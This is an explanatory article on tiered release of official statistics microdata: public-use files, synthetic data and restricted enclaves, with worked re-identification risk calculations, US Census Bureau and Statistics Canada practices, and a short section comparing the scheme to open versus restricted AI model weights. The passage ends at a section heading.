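# Public-use files, synthetic data and restricted microdata: tiered release in official statistics and its use as a template for AI model weights

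## What the tiers are and what they are for

Tiered release means issuing one dataset in several versions, or tiers, each with its own conditions of use. National statistical offices such as the US Census Bureau rely on it because their most useful data, microdata, are also their most sensitive. Microdata files contain one record for each person, household or firm, rather than tables of totals. An agency removes detail from the records, or alters them, until it can let anyone download the result. It keeps the full records where only approved researchers can work on them. Some agencies also offer a file of artificial records generated by a statistical model.

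Researchers want records because a table shows only the combinations of characteristics its maker chose. *Equally Available to Anyone* (Magnuson and Ruggles, 2025), a history of the first census microdata, gives the example of teenage marriage and dropping out of high school. The US census never published a table of marital status by school enrolment by age, so nobody could study the connection from the printed volumes. Anyone who holds the records can make that table or any other. They can also compare members of the same household, or use regression to control for many characteristics at once.

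### One record in three versions

This example uses an invented survey respondent, a 47-year-old veterinarian who earned $312,400 last year and lives in Alder County, an invented rural county of 23,000 people. The table shows the kind of row a user would find in each tier.

| | Public-use file | Fully synthetic file | Restricted microdata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 45–49 | 51 | 47 |
| Occupation | Health professional | Veterinarian | Veterinarian |
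| County | Withheld | Alder County | Alder County |
| Income | $250,000 or more | $268,000 | $312,400 |

A *public-use file* is microdata that an agency has reduced in detail or altered so that anyone may download it. Here the agency has only coarsened the record, so it gives less detail but nothing false. The age has become a range, the occupation a broad group, and the income a category with no upper limit (top-coding). The agency has also removed the county. According to *Technical and Administrative Procedures*, a chapter of a 1993 National Research Council report on confidentiality in US government statistics, neither the Census Bureau nor the National Center for Health Statistics let a public-use file identify an area of fewer than 100,000 people, and Alder County has far fewer. An agency can go further and change values at random, which is called noise infusion, and some of what the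 file shows about the veterinarian would then be false.

Most public-use files also cover only a sample of the population, so an outsider who finds a row that fits the veterinarian cannot be sure that it is hers. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's primer for US agencies, explains how sampling protects people in this way.

*Synthetic data* are records that an agency draws from a statistical model of the confidential ones. In a fully synthetic file, the model generates every value, so the 51-year-old veterinarian in the table's synthetic row is not a real person. In a partially synthetic file, the agency keeps each real respondent's row but replaces some of the values, perhaps only income, with values from the model. A synthetic file can preserve patterns across rows, such as how pay differs between veterinarians and nurses or between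 Alder County and the next one, but only the patterns that the model captured. A user who has only the synthetic file cannot tell which those are.

Some agencies therefore offer a server alongside the synthetic file. A *verification server* reports how close a result from the synthetic data is to the same result from the confidential data, without revealing the confidential result. A *validation server* runs the user's code on the confidential data and returns results that staff have reviewed or that contain noise added to protect confidentiality.

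*Restricted microdata* are the detailed confidential records, which in this example omit only the veterinarian's name and address. Only approved users can see them, under legal conditions and often in an *enclave*, a controlled physical or remote computing environment from which users can take only reviewed results.

### Two duties

Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires a US statistical agency to produce and disseminate relevant and timely statistical information, and also to keep responses confidential and use them only for statistics. *Access Methods for United States Microdata* (Weinberg, Abowd and colleagues, 2007), a paper largely by Census Bureau staff, describes the tension between these duties. The need for protection makes an agency less open, while the public good, which justifies its budget, calls for releasing as much information as it can.

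Two statutes make the second duty legally binding. Title 13 of the US Code forbids Census Bureau staff to use what people and firms report for anything but statistics, or to publish it in a way that identifies any of them (U.S. Census Bureau, *Title 13*). The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) covers federal agencies generally. Under the current U.S. Code, an employee or agent who wilfully discloses information that an agency collected for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. CIPSEA protects data in "identifiable form", which the U.S. Code (2022) defines to include anything from which someone could reasonably infer a respondent's identity by indirect means, so deleting the names does not by itself exempt a file from the law.

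Confidentiality also has a practical purpose. Congress found in the same statute that statistics become less accurate and complete when public trust in these pledges declines. In an extreme case described by the National Research Council, a study of draft evaders who had fled to a neutral country never took place because the researchers could not convince potential interviewees that they would stay anonymous.

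### Restricting the data and restricting access

The 1993 report describes two ways of reconciling these duties. *Restricting the data* means limiting what a file contains by removing identifiers, dropping variables, widening categories or adding noise. *Restricting access* means setting conditions on who may use the data, for what purpose and where. British writers of the time called the two "safe data" and "safe setting", and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* later adopted the American terms. The more an agency restricts the data, the less it needs to restrict access, and vice versa.

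Either method fails if an agency relies on it too heavily. The public-use files of the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a Census Bureau household survey, omitted each household's state. The National Research Council pointed out that this ruled out many useful analyses of welfare programmes whose eligibility rules differed from state to state. An agency can also put so many conditions on a file that a researcher with a legitimate purpose cannot in practice get access to it. The Council's report concluded that agencies need both methods, often in combination.

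A public-use file relies on the first method and leaves access open or nearly open. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that the National Center for Health Statistics and the National Center for Education Statistics both require users of their public files to agree not to try to identify anyone.

An enclave relies mainly on restricted access, though the agency usually also removes names first and checks results before they leave. Licensing is another form of restricted access. The National Academies' *Current Agency and Organization Practices*, an account of a workshop held around 2000, reports that the National Center for Education Statistics had issued nearly 500 licences since 1991. These let researchers keep confidential files at their own workplaces, subject to unannounced inspections.

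A synthetic file with a validation server uses both methods. Anyone can write and test an analysis on the artificial records, and the agency then runs it on the real ones and decides which results to return. According to the National Academies, the National Center for Health Statistics already offered a rough form of this at the time of the workshop. Its staff gave users pseudo-data in the same format as the real file, so that they could debug their programs before e-mailing them in to run on the confidential records.

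### What counts as disclosure

*Disclosure* means learning from a release the identity behind a record or a confidential fact about a person or firm. Statisticians usually reason about it from the attacker's point of view. Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data*, considers a hypothetical intruder who has the published outputs and wants to learn something about a respondent.

*Identity disclosure* occurs when the intruder links a known person to a record. If the agency had published the veterinarian's exact age, occupation and county, a neighbour could have recognised her without a name, since a county of 23,000 people is unlikely to have two veterinarians aged 47. Even ordinary people are easy to single out. The National Research Council cites a count from a Dutch region of 83,799 households, of which 23,485 consisted of a father, a mother and two children. Of those families,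 16,008 (68 per cent) had a unique combination of parents' ages and children's ages and sexes.

*Attribute disclosure* occurs when the intruder learns something confidential about an identified person, such as the veterinarian's $312,400. In microdata this tends to follow immediately from identification, because whoever finds the person's row can read the rest of it. It can also happen in a table, as in a Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology example that counts benefit recipients by county. One county has only two recipients, and both receive between $40 and $59 a month, so anyone who knows a recipient there also knows roughly how much that person gets.

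*Inferential disclosure* occurs when a release lets someone estimate a person's confidential value more accurately than they otherwise could. The committee's example is income and house prices. Home purchase prices are typically public, so if a release shows a strong correlation between purchase price and income, a third party can estimate the veterinarian's income from the price of her house, even if she didn't take part in the survey.

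Agencies disagree about how much this last kind should worry them. Some set it aside for two reasons that the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives: people use statistics precisely to infer relationships, and a prediction from aggregate behaviour is often a poor guide to one individual. The National Research Council thought that agencies should still examine it, while accepting that only releasing nothing would eliminate the risk. The disagreement matters when judging a tier because a fully synthetic file can support a precise inference about a real person even if it contains no real records. A claim that a file is "safe" therefore means little unless the agency specifies which kinds of disclosure the file protects against.

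### Where the tiers came from

The public-use file came first. Until the middle of the twentieth century the Census Bureau published its results only as printed tables, and a researcher who needed a different table had to pay the Bureau to make it. In October 1959 Conrad Taeuber, an assistant director there, circulated a proposal from a group of demographers to publish the individual returns of a sample of households, without specific geographic identification. He insisted that the material be "equally available to anyone". The resulting file was a one-in-a-thousand sample of the 1960 census. Magnuson and Ruggles date its announcement to 12 October 1962, and *Census Bureau Microdata*, a Bureau working paper, dates its release to 1963. Non-profit organisations paid $1,500 for the tapes and could copy them freely.

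This model did not suit data on firms, which are heavily skewed and therefore harder to protect than data on people. Agencies have only rarely published business microdata. In the mid-1980s the Census Bureau instead brought researchers into its headquarters, where it set up the Center for Economic Studies. Academic fellows there took an oath as special employees and worked on files that tracked businesses over time. The Bureau later opened more research data centers, its name for its enclaves, in Boston, Pittsburgh and California, and Weinberg and colleagues counted nine in 2007.

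Synthetic data began with a suggestion by the statistician Donald Rubin, during a discussion at a March 1991 conference convened by the panel that wrote the 1993 report. Rubin had developed multiple imputation, a method that fills the gaps in a survey with several plausible values from a model. He suggested using it to create whole artificial files, so that agencies would release no respondent's actual data. The report described his idea and the open questions about how far such files could satisfy users and what legal and research standing any inferences from them would have. A 1993 paper by Roderick Little, which the panel commissioned, covered related techniques. In one, the agency deletes sensitive values and imputes replacements. In another, it cuts records into pieces and recombines them into synthetic ones. According to the National Research Council, no agency had yet put simulated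 records into a public file.

### The same arrangement for AI models

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how it responds to an input. A developer that publishes *open weights* lets anyone download, run and modify the model. With *restricted weights*, the developer keeps the weights private or shares them only with approved parties, though the public may still use the model through a service. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can use it to pass on some of the stronger model's abilities without sharing its weights.

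A developer could copy the statistical agencies by publishing the weights of a weaker or distilled model and restricting access to those of its strongest model. The open model would correspond to the public-use or synthetic file, and the restricted weights to the microdata in the enclave. The comparison holds only if the open model can meet most outside users' needs but lacks whatever makes the stronger one too risky to publish, just as a good public-use file is useful to researchers without revealing who answered the survey.

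## Deciding which tier a dataset belongs in

Before choosing a tier for a new file, an agency's staff need to assess what it could reveal. They list the variables that an outsider could use to recognise someone, estimate how often a match on those variables would be correct, and judge how much harm a correct match would do. They then decide how far to reduce the data and what conditions to set on access. Any reduction changes the match estimate, so they may have to repeat the assessment.

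### Variables an intruder could match on

After removing direct identifiers such as names, staff list the indirect ones, such as age, occupation and county, that could single someone out in combination. Together, these variables form the *key*. Which variables belong in it depends on what an outsider can find elsewhere. *Access options*, guidance from the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), mentions voter lists, land registers and school records as files that someone could match against a survey. For the veterinarian in the earlier example, a register of licensed practitioners might supply occupation and county, and a voter list might supply age. Her income appears in neither, so the intruder can't use it to find her but hopes to learn it.

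### The chance of a correct match

Let L be the average number of people in the population who share one combination of key values, such as 47-year-old veterinarians in a county the size of Alder. Suppose the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with mean L, as counts of rare, independent events do. If the agency samples each person with probability p, the number of such people outside the sample also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean m = L(1 − p), regardless of how many are in the sample.

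Suppose the file contains exactly one 47-year-old veterinarian from Alder County. The probability that she is the only one in the county is exp(−m), where m is the expected number of others outside the sample. With a 1 per cent sample and an expected county total of L = 0.5, the probability is about 61 per cent. If the agency replaces the county with an area ten times as populous, L rises to 5 and the probability falls to 0.7 per cent.

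An intruder can still guess correctly when the record is not unique. If k other people share the combination, someone who picks one of the k + 1 candidates at random is right with probability 1/(k + 1). The average over the Poisson distribution is

Σ [exp(−m) mᵏ / k!] × 1/(k + 1) = (1 − exp(−m)) / m

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same change of geography cuts this figure from about 79 per cent to 20 per cent. The table adds the effect of five-year age bands, which multiply L by roughly five.

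| What the file shows | L | Chance that a sample-unique record is unique in the population | Expected chance of a correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| County, exact age | 0.5 | 61% | 79% |
| County, five-year age band | 2.5 | 8% | 37% |
| Area of 230,000, exact age | 5 | 0.7% | 20% |
| Area of 230,000, five-year age band | 25 | Almost zero | 4% |

In the third row almost no record is unique in the population, yet one match in five would be correct, so an agency that looks only at uniqueness will underestimate the risk. The 100,000-person minimum for areas in US public-use files would not be enough protection here. In an area of exactly that size, L is about 2.2, and 41 per cent of matches would be correct unless the agency also coarsened age or occupation.

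A smaller sample barely changes these figures, because m is already close to L at 1 per cent. It exposes fewer people but hardly reduces the risk to those who remain in the file. If the file covers everyone, p = 1 and m = 0, and every unique record is a certain match.

Tambay (2016) notes in *Statistical disclosure control for Public Use Microdata Files*, a Statistics Canada guide, that an agency has to assess the risk of the whole file as well as of single records. One way is to add up the chances of a correct match for all the sample-unique records. If a file has 1,000 such records, each with a 20 per cent chance, an intruder who tried them all would make about 200 correct matches.

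### Where the calculation breaks

The formula applies to an intruder who knows the target's key values exactly as the file records them, has nothing else to tell the candidates apart, and does not know whether the target took part in the survey. A neighbour who saw the interviewer at the veterinarian's door does know, so people outside the sample no longer protect the veterinarian, and only another record with the same key can. At L = 5 and p = 0.01 the expected number of such records is 0.05, so there is a 95 per cent chance that hers is the only one and the match is certain. The coarser geography that protected her from a stranger gives her almost no protection from the neighbour.

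The risk also rises when an intruder knows more. An intruder who knows that the veterinarian has three children has a longer key, and therefore a smaller L. Errors lower the risk, because some matches that the formula counts as correct will fail if she misreported her age or has moved since the survey.

L is hard to estimate. An agency often has to use the sample, which contains the least information about the rarest combinations. Because L is an average, it can also hide large differences. If veterinarians concentrate in farming areas, a single L will be too high for the towns and will make urban veterinarians look safer than they are. Household surveys also violate the model's assumption that people are independent, because members of one household enter the sample together.

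Nor does a low match rate rule out attribute disclosure, since everyone who fits the key may share the same confidential value.

### Adding harm: Statistics Canada's score

The chance of a match is the same whether a file contains medical diagnoses or favourite radio stations, so an agency also has to consider what a match would reveal. *The Framework behind the Confidentiality Classification Tool and its Role in Modernization* (Duggan, Gambino and colleagues, 2018) describes how Statistics Canada combined risk and harm in one score. The agency had previously treated information as either confidential or not. The new tool was a spreadsheet for staff who knew their data but were not necessarily experts in disclosure control. Staff rated four routes to disclosure by the effort an intruder would need, and a "high" rating meant that little effort was enough.

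| Route to disclosure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: direct identifiers in the product | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Attribute: grouping indirect identifiers | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Inferential: a probabilistic conclusion about someone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Residual: combining the product with others | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The tool's labels differ slightly from the usual ones. Matching the veterinarian by age, occupation and county would normally count as identity disclosure, but the tool puts it under "attribute" because the match uses indirect identifiers.

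The tool adds the four values, caps the sum at 10, and multiplies it by a sensitivity rating from 1 (the information is already public) to 5 (severe harm). It then converts the product, from 0 to 50, into a level from 0 to 9. In Duggan and colleagues' worked example, ratings of low, medium, high and medium give 0 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The sensitivity is 3, for reputational damage or embarrassment, so the product is 15, which puts the file at the bottom of the range for level 5 (15 to 20). Level 9 requires a product of at least 45.

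Because the tool uses multiplication, a file with four "low" ratings scores 0 however severe the harm would be, so a high sensitivity rating cannot compensate for underestimated risk. The agency chose the weights through internal consultation and set no numerical threshold between "medium" and "high". An agency that copied the tool could make scores from different teams easier to compare by tying the attribute rating to a match probability. Statistics Canada relied on a director's sign-off and an internal committee that compared assessments across programmes.

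### Choosing the conditions of access

The score describes only the data, because assessors had to ignore every safeguard outside the file. According to Clark's *COPAFS hosted Tiered Access Workshops*, a summary of two meetings of US statistical experts in 2019 and 2020, Statistics Canada combined the score with the user's accreditation to choose a form of access. The options were a research data centre, a remote system for submitting requests, a synthetic file or a public-use file. For its virtual data lab, Statistics Canada requires researchers to become deemed employees, swear or affirm an oath, obtain security clearance and pass a test. Affiliation with an accredited organisation raises a researcher's accreditation level.

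Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023), in *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, reject the idea that more trusted users should get easier conditions. They treat trustworthiness as a minimum requirement, and in their scheme the risk in the data alone determines the tier. They consider accidents much more common than deliberate misuse, and their approach guards against accidents better, since even an honest researcher can publish a table with too few people in a cell.

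The UK Data Service, a national repository, sorts data into three tiers. *Open* data are available to anyone. *Safeguarded* data, which Clark compares to a limited public-use file, require the user to state a research purpose. *Controlled* data include personal data that researchers must analyse in a secure lab.

The controlled tier draws on the *Five Safes*, a framework for describing the conditions of access to any dataset:

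- **Projects:** whether the use is lawful, ethical and well designed.
- **People:** whether users have training and face sanctions for misuse.
- **Settings:** whether the place or system prevents copying.
- **Data:** how much identifying detail remains in the file.
- **Outputs:** who checks results before publication.

The Five Safes framework helps identify which protections a proposed tier depends on. A public-use file relies almost entirely on safe data, while an enclave relies mainly on the other four safes. The framework does not assign a score or set a threshold.

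Marcotte and colleagues argue that three tiers are too few. They propose seven, each with more controls than the last.

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 Unrestricted | Terms of use only |
| 1 Registered | Contact details and possibly a research purpose |
| 2 Approved | Approval before download, encryption, a private location |
| 3 Local | An agreement signed by the institution, an end date, no internet connection, output checked by the researcher |
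| 4 Remote | Analysis on a controlled server, output checked by trained staff outside the project |
| 5 Vault | A monitor present during access |
| 6 Batch | No sight of the records, only approved results |

The disagreement is partly about labels, since the UK controlled tier already covers several kinds of access. The seven-tier list is more useful to a designer because it shows the burden each step puts on the researcher. Marcotte and colleagues regard every added control as an obstacle to research, justified only when the risk requires it.

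### What an enclave adds

The main US enclaves are the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, most of them on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page gave their number as 37 in February 2026. Seven other federal agencies supply data through them, according to the Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* page.

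The centres give access to material that public-use files rarely or never include, such as business microdata, federal tax information, records that link employees to employers, and detailed geography. Researchers can also link surveys to each other, follow the same firm or person over time, and bring in their own data on individuals. The U.S. Census Bureau uses identifiers such as names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to assign each person a code that links the new file to others in the network. The Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists a minimum cost of $25,000 per dataset for this service as of fiscal year 2024. Public-use files cannot support such linkage without also helping an intruder, and the model conditions in IHSN's guidance forbid users of these files to attempt any link that could identify someone.

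To enter, a researcher needs an approved project and Special Sworn Status, which makes them subject to the same penalties as Bureau employees. The project must have a statistical purpose, benefit the Bureau's own programmes and need data that no public file provides. The Bureau may take up to twelve weeks to review a proposal. The researcher is then fingerprinted and undergoes a background investigation, and should expect to wait at least three to four months before starting work. Applicants must be affiliated with a US institution and have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months. Experienced users can work remotely on some projects, but not on Census Bureau projects that use tax information.

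Inside, users work at terminals without hard drives or internet access, and the data stay on Census Bureau servers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), most output approved for release consists of estimates from statistical models, with a few small tables to describe the sample. Each estimate must rest on a minimum number of people or households. For business data, it must rest on a minimum number of firms and establishments, and a few firms must not dominate the sample. Researchers should allow six weeks for a typical review, but they can get a faster one if they request only the sign and statistical significance of their estimates.

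Reviewers also keep a record of what each project has released, because results that are harmless separately can reveal confidential data when combined. If a researcher publishes average sales for 40 firms and later for 39 of the same firms, anyone can calculate the missing firm's sales.

Estimates for areas with fewer people than the least populous state often need added noise. But the handbook dates from February 2026, and on 4 June the Department of Commerce limited the Census Bureau's data products to coarsening and suppression, according to The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). If the order also covers researchers' output, the Bureau will have to coarsen or withhold those estimates instead of adding noise.

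### What the centres did for economics

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, used the network's gradual expansion to measure the effect of access. Between 1994 and 2019, 31 centres opened. The study followed 10,060 empirical economists in the United States and compared those whose own institution gained a centre with those who had none nearby. Its main regressions controlled for fixed differences between researchers and for yearly trends among universities of similar research rank.

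The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the centres. In support of this, their publication records did not diverge before the openings, and the National Science Foundation, which helped fund the centres, tried to spread them evenly across the country. Theoretical economists, who had little use for the data, also showed no effect.

A local centre raised the number of papers using confidential data by about 0.006 per researcher per year. That more than doubles the average of 0.005, but it is only one extra paper for every 167 years of researchers' work. Publications in leading journals rose by 0.023 a year from a base of 0.126, or 18 per cent. Publications weighted by citations rose by 25 to 35 per cent, and policy documents cited more of the researchers' articles.

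Even if all the extra papers using confidential data had appeared in leading journals, they would account for only about a quarter of the increase in publications there. Nagaraj and Tranchero attribute much of the remainder to spillovers. When they excluded everyone who had used the data directly, the effects shrank by only 21 to 25 per cent. The gains were confined to economists who cited research from the centres or had colleagues using the data. This is consistent with people learning new questions and methods from those around them. But colleagues can also share other advantages, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for increased data use.

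Access was also uneven. Use of the data fell by more than half 50 miles from the centre, and beyond five miles the users were mainly researchers with outside funding, who could hire assistants to go there for them. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) found that 589 of 91,570 economics articles from 1991 to 2019 used the data. Of those 589, 59 per cent had at least one author who had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38 per cent of the other articles.

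Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that a centre costs up to $185,000 a year and that the publications alone would justify this cost if four or five universities shared the centre. Their study compares economists near a centre with economists further away, so it cannot show whether remote access or a more detailed public file would have achieved as much for less money.

### Reducing the data or restricting access

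The choice depends mainly on whether users need the detail that creates the risk. A national study of pay by occupation loses little if the data give only five-year age bands and large areas, which in the worked example reduce the chance of a correct match to 4 per cent. The agency should publish the data in that form. A study of veterinary shortages in rural counties needs to know the county. Any reduction strong enough to protect the veterinarian would remove information the study needs, so the agency should keep the detail and restrict access.

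Some files can't be made safe without removing so much detail that they stop being useful. Business surveys often include every large firm, so p = 1 for the firms that are easiest to recognise, and the biggest employer in an industry can be identified by its size alone. IHSN gives enterprise surveys and complete censuses as examples of data for an enclave. Files also remain risky when the likely intruder is a neighbour or relative who knows that the target responded, since moderate coarsening offers little protection against them.

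Restricting a dataset reduces its use in research, which a disclosure review does not measure. Almost 4 per cent of the economists in Nagaraj and Tranchero's sample had published with data from the centres, and distance and expense kept many others away. An agency that moves a popular public-use file into an enclave should therefore expect to lose most of its users, starting with students and less well-funded researchers. If the harm from a match would be modest, a licence may be better than an enclave. IHSN recommends that applicants for a licensed file show why the public version does not meet their needs.

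For many household surveys, the agency can offer both a public file and a restricted version in an enclave. The public file should then include some margin of safety, because the agency can tighten the enclave's rules later but cannot recall a file once people have downloaded it. Weinberg and colleagues reported in 2007 that the internet had made public files easier to decode and that agencies had responded by putting less in them.

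## Producing a public-use file

The American Community Survey (ACS) is the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey on work, income, housing and family. Each year the Bureau publishes a public-use microdata sample (PUMS) from the answers. The 2024 file covers about 1 per cent of the US population, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Staff make the file using some steps that only remove detail and others that make some values false. This section describes the steps they used up to the 2024 data, before the order of June 2026 restricted their methods.

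Most of the numerical thresholds come from two papers by Census Bureau staff, *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques at the U.S. Census Bureau* (Lauger, Wisniewski and McKenna, 2014) and *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019). The documentation for the latest files lists the same methods but gives few of the thresholds, so some of them may have changed.

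### Removing identifiers and subsampling

Staff first delete names, addresses and other direct identifiers, so that intruders can't use them to look someone up. This also prevents users from using them to link the records to another source.

They then keep only some of the responding households. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2020-2024)* describes how staff sort each state's households by area, type of housing, household type and the householder's characteristics. Staff then go down the list from a random starting point and select households at a fixed interval. With an interval of 2.5, they would take every second or third household. Similar households are close together in the list, so the selection represents all kinds. Everyone in a selected household enters the file.

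Subsampling helps protect against a neighbour who saw an interviewer at the veterinarian's door, because the neighbour knows that the veterinarian answered the survey but not whether her household is in the public file. McKenna and Haubach note that the Bureau's public files from its other household surveys lack this protection because they contain every respondent.

Releasing only some of the records increases sampling error. In a simple random sample, keeping half the records raises standard errors by about 41 per cent (a factor of √2), which hurts studies of small groups most. Staff partly compensate by adjusting each record's weight, the number of people or homes it represents, so that the file matches certain published ACS figures, such as the total population of each area.

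### Merging areas and categories

The Bureau calls limiting geographic detail its main protection for the file. The smallest area the file shows is the Public Use Microdata Area, or PUMA. IPUMS USA, a project that redistributes census microdata, confirms that PUMAs in the 2024 file meet the usual minimum of 100,000 people. Alder County would share a PUMA with its neighbours, which hides the veterinarian among more candidates but prevents anyone from using the file to study the county on its own. Comparisons over time also become harder when the Bureau redraws the boundaries, as it did after the 2020 census.

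The minimum applies to every area that a user could identify by combining variables. If a file also says whether a home is urban or rural, the urban and rural parts of a PUMA must each meet it. More detailed files need larger areas, such as the minimum of 250,000 people for the Survey of Income and Program Participation. After the 2000 census, the Bureau offered users either a 5 per cent sample with areas of at least 100,000 people or a 1 per cent sample with much more detailed variables and areas of at least 400,000. The National Academies workshop report calls the 100,000 minimum a rule of thumb without a real quantitative basis.

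Staff also merge small categories, because each published category of a variable must contain at least 10,000 people or households nationwide. Veterinarians, for example, are numerous enough to keep their own category. Merging makes it harder for an intruder to identify someone they know has a rare ancestry or occupation, but it also prevents studies of groups below the limit.

Neither minimum applies to combinations of characteristics. In a country of about 340 million, a category with 10,000 members has about three members, on average, in a PUMA of 100,000 people. Age and sex will often be enough to tell those three apart.

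### Rounding and top-coding

Staff round dollar amounts so that an intruder who has an exact figure from a payroll or court file cannot search for it. They round amounts from $1,000 to $49,999 to the nearest $100, and larger amounts to the nearest $1,000. The veterinarian's $312,400 becomes $312,000. The error never exceeds 5 per cent for amounts of $1,000 or more, so rounding does little harm except to studies that need exact amounts, such as those testing whether people keep their income just below a benefit limit.

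Very high values can identify people even after rounding, so staff top-code them. The cutoff is whichever is higher, the value that captures the top 0.5 per cent of all cases or the value that captures the top 3 per cent of non-zero cases. If 400 people in a file of 10,000 have farm income, the first rule would cap 50 of them and the second 12, so staff would cap 12. The 2023 list in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Files* covers 24 variables, including wages, rent, age and travel time to work. The Bureau replaces each value at or above a state's threshold with the mean of all such values in that state.

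The table shows two versions of top-coding applied to ten invented incomes, in thousands of dollars. The ninth is the veterinarian's. Both versions replace incomes above $250,000, the first with $250,000 and the second with the mean of those higher incomes.

| Person | Actual income | Fixed cap | Mean of capped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
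| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 9 | 312 | 250 | 410 |
| 10 | 508 | 250 | 410 |
| **Total** | 1,200 | 880 | 1,200 |
| **Mean** | 120 | 88 | 120 |
| **Median** | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.572 | 0.467 | 0.556 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. With n incomes ranked from lowest (x₁) to highest (xₙ), the formula is

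G = 2 Σ i·xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

The fixed cap removes 27 per cent of all income and makes the group look much more equal than it is. Using the mean preserves the total but slightly lowers the Gini coefficient, because it erases the difference between the two highest earners. The median is the same in all three columns because top-coding does not affect the middle of the distribution.

Even the second version preserves totals only for the group over which staff calculate the mean. If persons 9 and 10 live in different PUMAs, the file overstates total income in the veterinarian's PUMA by $98,000 and understates it in the other by the same amount. Pay differences between men and women at the top of a state's distribution also disappear, because every capped person in the state has the same value.

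The Bureau would not allow this example because it requires at least three values above the threshold. With only two, the veterinarian could double the published mean of $410,000, subtract her own income and learn that the other person earned $508,000. If there were a third, the same calculation would give her only the sum of the other two incomes.

For the annual income supplement to the Current Population Survey, the Bureau instead ranks the people with incomes above the threshold and swaps incomes between those of similar rank. This preserves the spread of top incomes, which using a single mean removes, but gives most of those people somebody else's income.

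### Swapping and other false values

Before drawing the public sample, staff look for ACS households with an unusual combination of characteristics and swap each with a partner household in a different area. When McKenna and Haubach described the procedure, partners had to have the same numbers of adults and children. Because of the swaps, an intruder who finds a household that seems to fit the target can't be sure that the household lives in the area shown.

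Swapping mainly protects tables for small areas. Swapping two households within the same PUMA does not change the public file, which identifies no smaller area, but a swap across PUMA boundaries weakens the link between where people live and their other characteristics. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* describes how, in the 2010 census, the Bureau swapped a white married couple on Liberty Island, New York, with an Asian household, so the published data gave the wrong race for the island's residents.

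Swapping fails for people in group quarters, such as nursing homes and student dormitories, because exchanging a nursing-home resident with a student produces nonsense. Staff instead find the people whose characteristics make them unique and replace the values responsible with values from a statistical model. They do not change the location or type of facility. The resulting data support analysis only of the relationships included in the model.

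Staff also replace home values and property taxes with modelled figures, because public records often list the real ones. A study of how heavily a particular kind of house is taxed therefore depends partly on the Bureau's model.

Two further steps involve random changes. Lauger and colleagues report that in households of ten or more people, which are easy to recognise, staff replace each person's age with one drawn from the same broad age group. This stops someone who knows all the children's ages from using them to find the family, but it also means researchers can't study the gaps between births in large families. Staff also alter some weights to disguise a household's probability of selection, since an exact weight could offer a clue to its location. This makes estimates that use those weights slightly less accurate.

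Mistakes in these steps can seriously distort the data. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010), in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, compared public-use files with the Bureau's published tables and found that population estimates by age and sex differed by as much as 15 per cent for men and women aged 65 and over. The errors affected files from the 2000 census, the ACS for 2003–2006 and the Current Population Survey for 2004–2009. The files understated labour-force participation near retirement age and overstated it at older ages. Alexander and colleagues traced the errors to disclosure-avoidance procedures that the Bureau had misapplied.

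### What users can correct for

A user can allow for top-coding because the Bureau publishes each state's thresholds and replacement means. In the fixed-cap column above, the user knows that persons 9 and 10 each earn at least $250,000, so the median is reliable and the true total is at least $880,000. A regression can treat the two incomes as unknown amounts above the threshold. Merged areas and categories are just as easy to handle when their boundaries are published, because the user knows which distinctions are missing.

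Undisclosed swapping allows no such correction. Suppose two areas of equal size have mean incomes of $60,000 and $40,000, and the agency exchanges a share s of households between them at random. The difference in the file is

$20,000 × (1 − 2s)

If s is 5 per cent, the file shows a difference of $18,000. A user who knows s can divide by 0.9 to recover the true difference of $20,000, but without s the user cannot tell whether it is $18,000, $20,000 or more. In practice the user would also need to know how the Bureau selects households to swap, because it chooses unusual households rather than random ones. The file comes with additional sets of weights for estimating sampling error, but they do not measure the error from swapping.

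Ad hoc suppression causes a similar problem. If a reviewer decides that person 10 is too recognisable and deletes the record, the mean of the other nine incomes is about $77,000 instead of $120,000. A user who sees nine records has no reason to suspect that one is missing. If the reviewer blanks only the income, the user can't tell whether the person refused to answer or earned too much to show. A published rule, such as withholding all incomes above $250,000, would let the user treat the missing value as an income above that threshold.

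### Why agencies keep some parameters secret

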